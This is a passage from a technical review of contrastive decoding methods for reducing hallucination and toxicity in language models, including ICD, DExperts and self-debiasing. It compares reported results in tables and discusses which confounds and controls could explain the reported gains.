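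*Predicting Rewards Alongside Tokens* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Otter, a method that gets both sets of predictions from one pass. Otter widens the main model's layers with trainable weights and attention heads. The new parts take the original model's internal activations as input, but blocks of zeros prevent them from changing those activations, so the model's normal predictions stay the same. In detoxification with GPT-2, running a separate anti-expert used 2.02 times as much memory and took 1.98 times as long as running the model alone. Otter used 1.13 times as much memory and took 1.02 times as long, and it reduced toxicity slightly more.

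No published work appears to test Otter with a model induced to hallucinate. Zhang and colleagues suggested a simpler option, training only an extra output head to produce the hallucinations. Yuan and colleagues tried the equivalent for toxicity, and it reduced toxicity about two thirds as much as the anti-expert did. An output head can only reinterpret what the main model has already computed, so it may not be enough for falsehoods either.

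### Access to token probabilities

The induced model must share the main model's vocabulary, so it usually has to come from the same family. If one model treats "Honolulu" as a single token and the other splits it into three, there is no *q* to compare with *p*. Gema and colleagues also chose their smaller model to match the main model's vocabulary.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can get all the token probabilities, but commercial interfaces often return only those of the most probable tokens, or none.

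A partial list of token probabilities can be enough for the main model because the plausibility filter removes unlikely tokens. With the filter at 0.1, at most 20 tokens can pass when the most likely one has a probability above about 0.35, so the top 20 would include every candidate. When the main model is less certain, the list could miss some candidates. The user would also need the induced model's probability for each candidate, including any that it ranks very low.

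Neither model can continue until the next token has been chosen using their combined score. A user of a closed model would therefore have to send a separate request for every token, which would make a long answer slow and expensive. The company that runs the model doesn't have this problem because it can compute both sets of probabilities on its own servers.

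## Tests of whether the induced errors cause the gains

ICD is supposed to work because its induced model tends to produce falsehoods. But fine-tuning on false answers also changes a model's style, and ICD's induced model starts from different weights than the main model, so these differences could explain some or all of the gains. Several published comparisons are relevant to this question, although the researchers mostly ran them for other reasons.

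### Subtracting a model that nobody trained to err

Zhang and colleagues also subtracted the base version of Llama 2 from the chat version without first training it on false answers.

| Subtracted from Llama-2-7B-Chat | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (greedy decoding) | 37.62 | 54.60 | 28.12 |
| Untouched base model | 41.79 | 60.44 | 34.38 |
| Base model fine-tuned on false answers | 46.32 | 69.08 | 41.25 |
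| Share of the full gain from the untouched model | 48% | 40% | 48% |

Decoding away from the untouched base model accounts for 34 of the 71 extra questions on which ICD ranks the best answer first. Training that model on false answers adds the other 37.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain from subtracting the untouched base model to a gap in truthfulness. The base model's MC1 is 28.68, about 9 points below the chat model's, and honesty is one of the aims of chat training. On this view, the base model is already a mild form of induced model. This is plausible, but chat training also changes tone, length and willingness to hedge, and subtracting the base model amplifies all of these changes. The result therefore gives only weak support to ICD's explanation.

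The effect of the false answers is also hard to interpret. False summaries and false dialogue replies raised MC1 almost as much as false answers to questions did. These texts differ a lot in length and format, which suggests the gain doesn't depend on penalising one format. But ChatGPT wrote all three sets, so the induced models may have learned ChatGPT's phrasing as well as a tendency to state falsehoods.

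### Cancelling the wording

Another possible explanation for the gains is that the subtraction corrects for how common an answer's wording is. ICD's TruthfulQA score is a likelihood ratio, so the effect of unusual phrasing mostly cancels, whether or not the induced model has learned any falsehoods.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, showed how much this can matter. In one example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options include "Whirlpool bath" and "Puddle". A language model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub", which isn't an option, leaving little for "Whirlpool bath". In another example, GPT-3 gave "it was 3:30AM" roughly a fiftieth of the probability of "it was 3 AM" as the reason a bar closed, although both are reasonable.

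Their remedy is to score each answer by

P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral phrase)

where the neutral phrase is something like "the answer is:". The logarithm of this ratio is a form of pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much the question raises the probability of the answer. It has the same form as ICD's score at β = 1 without a filter. But the subtracted run never sees the question, so it can't favour a false answer to it.

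With the largest GPT-3 model, the likelihood ratio raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a science test, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier part of ARC. The OpenBookQA gain is larger than any MC1 gain that Zhang and colleagues report for ICD. Because the tests are different and the models are older, the comparison shows only that a likelihood ratio can produce large gains without induced errors.

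The earlier question about Viking helmets shows how this could happen on TruthfulQA. Suppose the subtracted model has no information about Vikings and just assigns higher probability to short answers. The probabilities are again invented.

| Answer | Status | P (main) | Q (wording only) | P/Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nothing, the helmets were plain." | true, best | 0.010 | 0.002 | 5 |
| "Nothing." | true | 0.030 | 0.020 | 1.5 |
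| "Horns." | false | 0.020 | 0.020 | 1 |
| "Wings." | false | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.5 |

MC1 rises from 0 to 1, MC2 from 0.62 to 0.81 and MC3 from 0.5 to 1. The earlier version of this example used an induced model that strongly favoured "Horns", and the scores were almost the same.

It is less certain that competition between phrasings explains Holtzman and colleagues' own gains. They tested this by reversing the questions in COPA, a test of cause and effect, so that the model scored the same text after each option and the options' wordings couldn't compete for probability. If competition had been lowering the ordinary scores, reversing the questions should have raised them. It raised them for only four of the eight GPT models, and the largest model's score fell from 85.2% to 83.6%.

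Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) argue more generally, in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, that accuracy can rise for reasons other than reduced competition. They found that the ratio helps when models don't see the answer options, but generally reduces accuracy when the options are shown to models that benefit from seeing them. In ICD's TruthfulQA test, the model scores each answer without seeing the others, the condition in which the ratio tends to help.

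Wiegreffe and colleagues also point out that the ratio penalises answers that suit many questions. On TruthfulQA this might lower the score of a true but generic answer such as "Nothing happens."

Subtracting the 7B chat model from the 13B one lowered MC1 by almost 10 points, but this is weak evidence against the wording explanation. The subtraction should cancel common wording just as well, but it also cancels much of the preference for true answers, because the 7B chat model also sees the question and is about as truthful as the 13B one. To isolate the effect of wording, the subtracted model has to favor the same wording as the main model but be worse at telling true answers from false ones. Both the base model and a model fine-tuned on falsehoods fit that description.

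The two explanations therefore overlap, but they differ in what kind of induced model is needed. If the main model favours a myth only because its wording is common, subtracting a model with no information about the answer is enough. If the question itself makes the myth more probable than the truth, the subtracted model has to favour the myth even more strongly than the main model does.

FACTOR offers a partial test, because its false options are variants of the true continuation and so presumably share much of its wording. Sheng and colleagues found small losses on FACTOR with an induced model trained on false question-answer pairs, which is roughly what the wording explanation predicts. But differences in wording between supplied options can't explain ICD's gain on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answers. A change in the length or directness of those answers might explain it.

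### DHI without its modified loss

Guo and colleagues tested a version of DHI that kept the changed attention mask and the filter but dropped the modified loss, which is supposed to make the induced model avoid correct answers. In another version, they set the strength of that loss, α, to 0.

| Decoding | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 37.6 | 54.6 | 28.1 |
| ICD | 40.5 | 69.7 | 41.3 |
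| DHI | 41.9 | 72.6 | 45.0 |
| DHI without the modified loss | 40.5 | 70.7 | 43.0 |
| DHI with α = 0 | 39.5 | 68.7 | 41.2 |

Without the modified loss, DHI kept 67% of its gain over greedy decoding on MC1 and almost 90% on MC2 and MC3. It matched ICD on MC1 and did slightly better on the other two scores.

The significance of this depends on whether the training answers were true or hallucinated, which the paper leaves unclear.

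If the model without the modified loss was trained on correct answers, ordinary training on true statements produced an induced model as useful as ICD's. False text would then be unnecessary, and most of the gain would have to come from the format of the answers, the difference between base and chat models, or errors that training on true statements happens to cause. If the model was instead trained on hallucinated answers, it was essentially ICD with a different attention mask and should score like ICD. Training on correct answers seems more likely because DHI's loss needs sentences in which the correct answer is marked, and an ablation would normally change only the loss.

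The row with α = 0 is also ambiguous, because the paper's text and formula are inconsistent about α. At 0, the model trains either on the whole sentence as usual or on everything except the answer, and neither pushes it away from the truth. Guo and colleagues conclude that performance is much worse without induced hallucinations, but they are comparing this version with the full method. The α = 0 version still raised MC2 by 14 points over greedy decoding, which is 78% of DHI's full gain.

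The induced model may have made many errors even if its training data was true. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on true biographies, its factual precision was only 28.7%. Subtracting such a model's predictions could penalise real errors even though the model wasn't trained on any.

### Evidence from models that describe images

The most direct tests of contrast use models that answer questions about images. The tested methods run the same model twice, the second time with a corrupted input that is supposed to make it hallucinate.

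Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, examined such methods on POPE, where "Yes" is the right answer to half the questions. On one set, LLaVA-v1.5-7B with greedy decoding said "Yes" only 39.2% of the time. Visual contrastive decoding, which subtracts the predictions for a noisy copy of the image, raised that share to 46.4% and increased accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, where the model already said "Yes" too often, the method worsened the imbalance and lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

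The noisy image had mostly made the model answer "No", not hallucinate absent objects, so subtracting the predictions from that image pushed answers towards "Yes". To show that this push could explain the gain, Yin and colleagues built sham methods unrelated to hallucination. One changed the answer to "Yes" whenever the two probabilities were close, and it scored 89.6% on the first set, one point more than visual contrastive decoding.

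They also tested the plausibility filter without subtraction. With sampling, the filter alone raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points across three models and three sets of questions, compared with 2.0 for visual contrastive decoding. The filter therefore accounts for about 70% of the gain, less than the "nearly all" they claim.

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, from July 2026, extends this work by testing whether the subtraction targets hallucinations. The researchers gave LLaVA-v1.5-7B 9,000 POPE questions, and it answered "Yes" incorrectly to about 260 and correctly to 3,453. For each of these answers, they measured how far the subtraction moved the log-odds of "Yes" against "No".

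Their main measure, the AUC, is the probability that the method shifts a randomly chosen wrong "Yes" answer further from "Yes" than a randomly chosen right one. A method that shifts right and wrong answers alike would score 0.5.

| Method | Corruption | AUC | Mean shift, wrong "Yes" | Mean shift, right "Yes" | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual contrastive decoding | noise in the image | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 85.04% |
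| Instruction contrastive decoding | misleading instruction | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 85.04% |
| Self-introspective decoding | only the least informative parts of the image | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 85.89% |

Visual contrastive decoding pushed 96.5% of the wrong answers further towards "Yes". Instruction contrastive decoding pushed most of them in the right direction, but by far too little to change the typical answer, which was 3.16 from the point where it would switch.

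Greedy decoding scored 85.49%. Adding a constant 0.84 to the log-odds of "Yes" on every question raised this to 86.86%, higher than all three methods, although the constant uses no information about the image. The researchers also replaced each method's shifts with their average. This raised accuracy to 86.48% for visual contrastive decoding and 86.43% for self-introspective decoding, and lowered it by 0.11 points for instruction contrastive decoding. The variation in the shifts between questions therefore harmed two of the methods and barely helped the third.

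The test was sensitive enough to find a targeted correction, since an artificial shift built from a classifier for the object's presence reached an AUC of about 0.89. A similar classifier also detected the object's presence from the corrupted runs, with AUCs from 0.777 to 0.940. The useful information is therefore in both runs and largely cancels in the subtraction.

For self-introspective decoding, the conclusion that the shifts are unrelated to hallucination is too strong. The method seems to distinguish right from wrong answers somewhat, with an AUC of 0.691, though it does not beat a constant. The researchers dismiss this AUC partly because hallucination explains less than 3% of the variation in the method's shifts. But only 7% of the "Yes" answers were hallucinations, and with a group that small, an AUC of 0.69 corresponds to roughly 3% even if the relationship is real.

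The second half of the study is about captions. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention at least one invented object, so lower is better. The filter is set at 0.1.

| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Self-introspective decoding | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the filter alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
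| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best on every model. The researchers then replaced the subtraction with random noise of the same average size and spread. With LLaVA, 57.2% of captions contained an invented object under visual contrastive decoding, compared with 51.4% under the matching noise. For self-introspective decoding, the figures were 51.8% and 51.5%. The noise was small and probably left most word choices unchanged, so the comparison mainly shows that these captions would have been no worse without the subtraction.

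The finding that contrast raised invented objects more often than it lowered them is weaker evidence than it looks. It covers only words that appeared in the captions, and the count is biased because words that contrast raised were more likely to appear there. Among the ten most likely candidates at each step, contrast raised invented objects more often than it lowered them in only three of nine combinations of model and method. Self-introspective decoding also favoured real objects over invented ones, on average, in all three models.

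### How far this carries over to text

ICD trains a model to state falsehoods, whereas these methods corrupt an input to try to induce hallucinations. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the contrast, the output was full of fabrications, while the noisy images mainly produced the answer "No". ICD's baseline already used greedy decoding, so the filter can't have produced ICD's gains by making sampling more like greedy decoding, and ICD used no filter on TruthfulQA.

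A single constant can't explain the TruthfulQA gains either, because the answers aren't a choice between "Yes" and "No". The nearest equivalent would be a fixed preference for certain wordings, such as answers that open with a negation, and nobody has ruled that out.

On one text task, ICD seems to have pushed the model towards one verdict without making it much better at detecting hallucinations. *Improving Factuality in Large Language Models via Decoding-Time Hallucinatory and Truthful Comparators* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models could judge whether replies in a dialogue contained hallucinations. ICD raised accuracy from 45.1% to 47.2%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Precision rose from 43.9% to 47.8% and recall from 62.5% to 90.3%. These figures imply that the model gave the same verdict on about nine replies in ten, up from two in three.

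The best evidence that the induced errors matter comes from an ablation of RCD, which shifts the training questions in the direction that makes the false answer hardest to produce. Sheng and colleagues replaced these targeted shifts with random ones.

| Induced model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR, Wikipedia | FACTOR, expert | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 37.62 | 54.60 | 56.96 | 66.10 | 46.50 | 23.49 |
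| No shifts (ICD) | 46.32 | 69.08 | 57.66 | 68.64 | 50.88 | 26.23 |
| Random shifts | 38.31 | 65.56 | 38.92 | 55.50 | 50.88 | 26.26 |
| Targeted shifts (RCD) | 50.06 | 74.35 | 59.17 | 78.81 | 51.17 | 26.57 |

Random shifts removed nearly all of the gain in MC1 and lowered accuracy on FACTOR's Wikipedia passages to 18 points below greedy decoding. These scores therefore clearly depend on how the induced model goes wrong, not just on subtracting a damaged model.

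But this doesn't show that falsehood is the cause, because all three induced models were trained on false answers. Random shifts may have made the model erratic, so that subtracting it added noise. The results in the other columns also weaken the case for falsehood as the cause. With random shifts, MC2 kept about three quarters of ICD's gain, and the scores on TriviaQA and Natural Questions were within 0.03 points of ICD's. The form of the induced errors therefore made almost no difference on those two tests, where the model writes its own answers. Sheng and colleagues don't report subtracting the untouched base model on these tests, which would show whether the false answers contribute anything there.

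### Controls for a study of text

The most important missing control is to subtract a model fine-tuned on true answers in the same format. HaluEval's correct answers are unsuitable because they are much shorter than its false ones. The same writer would have to produce both sets at similar lengths, much as GPT-4o expanded the correct answers for DHI. Both fine-tuned models should also start from the chat model, to remove the difference between base and chat training.

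Yang and colleagues have already built something close to this. They fine-tuned one copy of the base model on hallucinated responses and another on factual ones, and combined them with the main model in the score

log p + b log p_true − c log p_false

where *b* and *c* are weights. If the weights are equal, whatever the two copies both learned about format cancels, leaving mostly the effect of true against false content. Subtracting each copy separately would be the control. Their two copies aren't perfectly matched, though, because only the factual one had an extra training step against hallucinated responses.

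Training a model on true answers can still make it less accurate, as the biographies showed. Restricting the training set to facts the model already gets right should limit this, and researchers would need to report each induced model's accuracy by itself. If the model trained on true answers stayed accurate and subtracting it still gave most of the gain, induced errors couldn't be the main cause.

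A researcher could get an even closer match by shuffling the true answers among questions of the same type, giving each date, for example, to a different question about dates. Nearly every answer would become false, but the set would keep exactly the same words and lengths. Any difference in results between subtracting a model trained on the original pairs and subtracting one trained on the shuffled pairs would have to come from how the answers relate to the questions.

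Two controls need no new training. One, used by Holtzman and colleagues, divides by the main model's own probability for each answer after a neutral phrase. This directly tests the wording explanation. The other, a textual version of the constant, averages the difference between the main and induced models for each token over many unrelated texts, then adds that fixed amount wherever the token appears. If this performed as well as ICD, the induced model's response to the particular question would contribute nothing. Tests that use sampling should also include the filter alone and greedy decoding as comparisons.

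Researchers could also measure selectivity as the July 2026 study did, by checking how often the induced model raises the probability of a false answer relative to that of a true one with similar wording. The 476 TruthfulQA pairs that Namjoo and colleagues selected to remove stylistic cues would suit this test. This test needs only the probabilities that the two models give to each answer, which ICD already computes.

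## Comparison with suppressing toxicity

ICD targets falsehoods with an approach that researchers first used against toxicity, meaning insulting, hateful or threatening language. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) showed in *DEXPERTS* that subtracting the predictions of a model deliberately made toxic can make another model's text much less toxic. The reported effect is far larger than ICD's effect on false claims in biographies, though some of the difference comes from how the two effects were measured.

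### Adding an expert and subtracting an anti-expert

DExperts runs two extra models beside the main one. The expert has learned from non-toxic text and the anti-expert from toxic text. If *p*⁺ is the probability that the expert gives a token and *p*⁻ the probability that the anti-expert gives it, the score is

log p + α (log p⁺ − log p⁻)

A token's final probability is proportional to p × (p⁺/p⁻)^α, so a token that the two extra models find equally likely keeps its original weight. The method also works without a separate expert. The main model then takes the expert's place, and the score becomes

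(1 + α) log p − α log p⁻

This is the same formula as contrast with strength *a*. Liu and colleagues used α = 2, which corresponds to β = 1.5 in ICD. This is a stronger contrast than the β = 2 that ICD uses for biographies.

Their main model was GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters. They made the expert and anti-expert by fine-tuning GPT-2 on online comments that people had labelled for a public competition. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had called toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million comments that no annotator had called toxic.

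The test used 10,000 harmless sentence openings from a collection called RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 sampled continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. Each token had to be among the main model's most probable ones, which together hold about 90% of the probability. This rule took the place of the plausibility filter. Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored each continuation from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic.

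| Decoding | Probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 | Average highest toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 0.527 | 25 |
| Non-toxic expert by itself | 0.464 | 0.485 | 41 |
| GPT-2 Large with the anti-expert only | 0.191 | 0.352 | 52 |
| GPT-2 Large with both | 0.128 | 0.314 | 32 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, so lower values suggest more fluent writing. The anti-expert alone removed most of the toxicity but doubled the perplexity. Adding the expert removed more toxicity and reversed most of the increase in perplexity. Human raters found the full method's text as fluent as GPT-2's, and they rated it less toxic than GPT-2's more often than they rated it more toxic.

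The method also needed little data. When Liu and colleagues trained the extra models on 40,960 tokens, or about 650 comments, fine-tuning took about three minutes on one graphics processor. The average highest toxicity score still fell to about 0.363, the score of the best earlier method. By comparison, ICD needed 10,000 false answers for its full gain on TruthfulQA.

### Why a matching expert helps

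An anti-expert trained on toxic comments also learns the style of online comments. GPT-2 learned from many kinds of web pages, so subtracting the anti-expert alone penalises that style along with the toxicity. An expert trained on non-toxic comments from the same source has much the same style, so subtracting the anti-expert from the expert cancels it.

Suppose the main model gives the harmless word "yeah" a probability of 0.02, and both extra models give it 0.06 because it is common in comments. With the anti-expert alone and α = 2, the contrast multiplies the word's weight by (0.02/0.06)², or 1/9. With both extra models the factor is (0.06/0.06)², which is 1. Now take an insult to which the main model gives 0.02, the anti-expert 0.12 and the expert 0.01. Its factor is 1/36 with the anti-expert alone and 1/144 with both. The expert therefore protects the harmless word and also strengthens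 the penalty on the insult. (These numbers are invented.)

The expert can also steer the output toward the wanted kind of text. Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on sentiment, using models trained on positive and negative film reviews. They collected 2,500 prompts that GPT-2 Large had continued negatively all 25 times. Subtracting the negative model alone made only 4% of the continuations positive, compared with 36% when they also added the positive model. Part of that difference may come from the higher α they used with both models, 3.2 instead of 2. But subtracting the negative model clearly wasn't enough to produce positive text on these prompts.

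ICD uses only an anti-expert. A factual question resembles the sentiment task because only a few answers to it are right, whereas almost any ordinary word avoids toxicity.

### What the expert would be for truth

The closest equivalent would be a model trained on true statements that match the false ones in topic, length and style. True biographies may not be suitable training data, because the model that Zhang and colleagues trained on them wrote mostly unsupported claims.

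That doesn't necessarily make it useless as an expert. The non-toxic expert was also only slightly less toxic than GPT-2 when it wrote by itself. What matters is how the expert differs from the anti-expert. A true token *t* overtakes a false token *f* when

(p⁺_t / p⁺_f) × (p⁻_f / p⁻_t) > (p_f / p_t)^(1/α)

If fine-tuning has made both extra models guess the same way about an obscure person, the left side is 1 and the main model's preference doesn't change. With the anti-expert alone, the same guesses could change the answer more or less at random. So a matching expert might prevent some harm even where it adds no knowledge.

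The closest published test is by Yang and colleagues, whose method adds a truthful model and subtracts a hallucinating one. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 37.62 on MC1 by itself, 39.53 with only the truthful model added, 48.38 with only the hallucinating model subtracted, and 50.74 with both. Subtraction alone gave 82% of the full gain, which is close to the toxicity result, where the anti-expert alone gave 84% of the full reduction.

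Yang and colleagues also tried building the hallucinating model from the chat version of Llama 2 instead of the base version. MC1 fell to 48.36, still nearly 11 points above the chat model alone. ICD's induced model starts from the base version, but this result suggests that the difference between base and chat training isn't needed for a large gain, at least when a truthful model is also present.

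An expert that retrieves documents could supply facts the main model lacks, such as a person's birthday, which subtraction alone can't do. Zhang and colleagues suggest contrasting such an expert with a model induced to hallucinate, and they compare this to DExperts. Another option is an expert with general chat training. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) combines a chat expert with an anti-expert and tests the combination on TruthfulQA and ToxiGen, a set of hateful statements about demographic groups.

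### Inducing toxicity with a prompt

*Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) made a model less toxic without training a second one. The method runs the model once on the normal prompt and once with an introduction saying that the following text contains, for example, a threat or hateful language. It treats words that become more probable in the second run as suspect.

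Their rule differs from the one in ICD and DExperts because it uses the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio. With *p* from the normal run and *q* from the induced one,

new weight = p if p ≥ q

new weight = p × e^(−λ(q − p)) if p < q

where λ sets the strength. (In the experiments, the multiplier never went below 0.01.)

In the earlier Derrick Rose example, the main model gives "two", "one" and "three" probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.10, and the induced model gives them 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15. At λ = 10, the weights of "two" and "three" both drop to about 0.06, while "one" stays at 0.40 and ranks first. A nonsense token with *p* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.0001 stays at 0.001, whereas it would rank first under ICD with β = 1 and no filter. The rule never raises a token's weight directly, so it doesn't need a plausibility filter to exclude nonsense tokens.

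Schick and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on 1,225 prompts chosen because they tend to produce highly toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 61.1% to 45.7% at λ = 10 and to 29.5% at λ = 100. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 17.5 to 21.4 at the stronger setting. People who read continuations of 100 prompts judged 39.0% of the continuations toxic without the method and 19.7% with it, and rated those produced with the method slightly more fluent.

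They didn't ask the model for harmless text because models at the time handled negation badly, and because a text introduced as "not racist" probably has something to do with racism. An instruction to be truthful avoids the first problem because it needs no negation. That may be one reason why the factual prompt contributed more than half of the MC1 gain when Lv and colleagues paired it with a hallucination prompt.

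Prompting can also produce training data. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) uses toxic prompts to make a model write toxic text, fine-tunes a model on that text, and then ranks tokens lower if the fine-tuned model favours them. This closely resembles ICD with a model's own errors as training data. The important difference is that a classifier can label toxic text automatically, whereas Zhang and colleagues needed people to find the model's real errors.

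### Results from 2026

Later tests of DExperts found smaller effects. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied it to four models with prompts from ToxiGen, which contains both implied and open hostility. They again counted how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, but used a different classifier, Detoxify.

| Main model | Toxicity probability alone | With DExperts | Reduction | Perplexity alone | With DExperts |
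|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54 | 0.48 | 11% | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.59 | 0.45 | 24% | 7.5 | 10.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.60 | 24% | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.29 | 51% | 10.7 | 28.2 |

The largest reduction came with by far the largest rise in perplexity. Shao and colleagues got better results by using contrast to rewrite toxic training text and then fine-tuning a model on the rewritten version. For GPT-2 XL, the toxicity probability fell to 0.48 when they rewrote the text with a prompt alone and to 0.26 when they added contrast with a small toxic model. But contrast had almost no effect when the rewriting model was 14 times larger than the toxic one.

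Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, reran the original DExperts with GPT-2 Large on 1,199 difficult prompts. They used three continuations per prompt and a temperature of 0.1, which makes sampling almost greedy. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell only from 63.9% to 56.2%. Changing the prompts and the sampling thus shrank the reduction from 75% to 12%. They suggest that another decoding method did badly at this temperature because the token probabilities were so concentrated that small adjustments rarely changed the outcome. The same may be true of DExperts.

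They also tested Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, but not with DExperts, which would have needed new extra models for each. Newer models still produce toxic text when given prompts that encourage it. At a temperature of 1, Qwen3-4B produced toxic text at least once in 25 tries on 63.7% of the difficult prompts, compared with 99.1% for GPT-2 Large. These models had no safety training, so chat models would probably produce less toxic text.

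Recent work often replaces the anti-expert with another signal. *DSCD* (2025) looks for toxic layers inside the main model and uses them to constrain its decoding. Saglam and Kalogerias repeatedly adjust the numerical form of the prompt until Perspective API scores the continuation below 0.5. This cut GPT-2 Large's toxic rate to 0.3%, but the figure is biased in the method's favor because Perspective API was used both to guide the method and to evaluate the result.

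### The effects side by side

The table expresses the main results as reductions in an unwanted outcome. The outcomes are too different for the percentages to be compared directly.

| Method | Unwanted outcome | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts, anti-expert only | at least one toxic continuation in 25 | 52.0% | 19.1% | 63% |
| DExperts, both | at least one toxic continuation in 25 | 52.0% | 12.8% | 75% |
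| DExperts, both, low temperature | at least one toxic continuation in 3 | 63.9% | 56.2% | 12% |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | toxic continuation | 61.1% | 29.5% | 52% |
| ICD, Llama-2-7B-Chat | unsupported claim in a biography | 36.2% | 33.7% | 7% |
| ICD, Llama-2-7B-Chat | best answer not ranked first on TruthfulQA | 62.4% | 53.7% | 14% |
| ICD, Mistral-7B-Instruct | best answer not ranked first on TruthfulQA | 60.9% | 41.5% | 32% |

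Counting prompts with at least one toxic continuation doesn't by itself exaggerate the relative effect of DExperts. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, 52.0% of prompts would correspond to about 2.9% of continuations, 19.1% to 0.8% and 12.8% to 0.5%. The reductions would then be 71% and 81%, even larger than in the table. (Some prompts are riskier than others, so this is only a rough conversion.)

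The same measure would make ICD look useless. Llama-2-7B-Chat's biographies contain about 46 claims each, and roughly a third of those claims are unsupported with or without ICD, so nearly every biography would have at least one unsupported claim either way.

Other differences favour DExperts more clearly. Its prompts were harmless, so the main model could nearly always continue them without toxicity. GPT-2 had no safety training, whereas Llama-2-7B-Chat had already been trained partly for honesty, which may have removed the errors that are easiest to suppress. The DExperts anti-expert was also trained on comments collected by Jigsaw, which helped to develop the toxicity classifier, Perspective API. Both may therefore reflect the same particular definition of toxicity, and an independent measure might show a smaller reduction.

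Still, the gap in the original results is too large to dismiss. With only a prompt, self-debiasing halved toxicity, as judged by human readers, on prompts chosen to be difficult, whereas ICD's dishonest prompt raised MC1 by a quarter of a point.

### Does toxicity show in the words?

One explanation is that a reader can usually recognise toxicity from the text alone, whereas falsity depends on facts about the world. "Chuikov was born in 1900" and "Chuikov was born in 1904" have the same form, but only the first is true. Insults are toxic in most sentences, so an anti-expert can learn to favour them from a few examples, and the penalty carries over to new prompts. The year 1904 is wrong for Chuikov but right for somebody else, so decoding can penalise it in the right place only if the induced model's predictions depend on the person and differ from the main model's.

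Several results fit this explanation. Schick and colleagues found that banning 403 words lowered the share of toxic continuations from 61.1% to 44.5%, about as much as their own method did at its weakest setting. No list of banned words could reduce false birth dates in this way. The difference between 650 comments and 10,000 false answers also fits, as does the result of training on good examples. A model can learn to write politely by imitating polite comments, but imitating true biographies mainly teaches it to write confident ones.

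Models also seem to recognise toxicity more easily than hallucination. When Schick and colleagues asked GPT-2 XL whether texts had undesirable attributes such as toxicity or threats, it was right 72.7% of the time on average. In Yang and colleagues' dialogue test, the much newer Llama-2-7B-Chat did worse than chance at spotting hallucinated replies. The toxicity test was easier, though, because it used texts from the two extremes of Perspective API's scale.

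But toxicity isn't always visible in single words. In an example by Liu and colleagues, a woman rejects a man's advance, and the word after "he grabbed" can be "her" or "his". Neither word is offensive, but "her" leads towards violence, and the toxic model favours it. Schick and colleagues also show that a model can write biased text using only harmless words. Their annotators agreed only moderately about what was toxic. The word list left nearly three quarters of the toxic continuations in place, while self-debiasing left about half. So contrast must be able to respond to context as well as vocabulary.

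The sentiment experiment is also a problem for the explanation. Sentiment is about as visible in the words as toxicity is, yet subtracting the negative model hardly helped when the prompt was strongly negative. Visibility evidently isn't enough if the text has to reach a particular target. This supports a second explanation, that toxicity is easy to suppress because there are so many acceptable alternatives. The two explanations lead to different predictions for questions with only two possible answers, one true and one false. Contrast should do well on these questions if the main obstacle is the shortage of true alternatives, since moving away from the false answer leads to the true one, but it should still do badly if the main obstacle is that falsehood isn't visible in the words.

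The best argument against a sharp divide between toxicity and falsehood is that many falsehoods also have a recognisable form. Popular myths are often dramatic or claim a simple cause and effect, such as the belief that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Namjoo and colleagues used surface features of this kind to tell TruthfulQA's true answers from its false ones, and an anti-expert could learn them much as it learns insults. ICD's largest gains are on TruthfulQA, as one would expect if it mostly suppresses such falsehoods.

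Invented detail can be recognisable too. A precise date or a childhood nickname in the biography of an obscure person is suspicious even to a reader who can't check it. The biography of Chuikov generated with the reversed contrast was full of such details. If an induced model produces them too readily, decoding away from it would make them less likely in the main model's text.

This kind of suppression can also remove true claims, because some surprising claims are true and some obscure people did have nicknames. A model that avoided specific details would make fewer claims, but ICD's biographies contained slightly more than before. Cues of this kind also can't explain why ICD changed Chuikov's birth year from 1904 to 1900, since both dates look equally plausible. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of ICD's corrections were like this one.

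## Which kinds of untruthfulness contrast can reach

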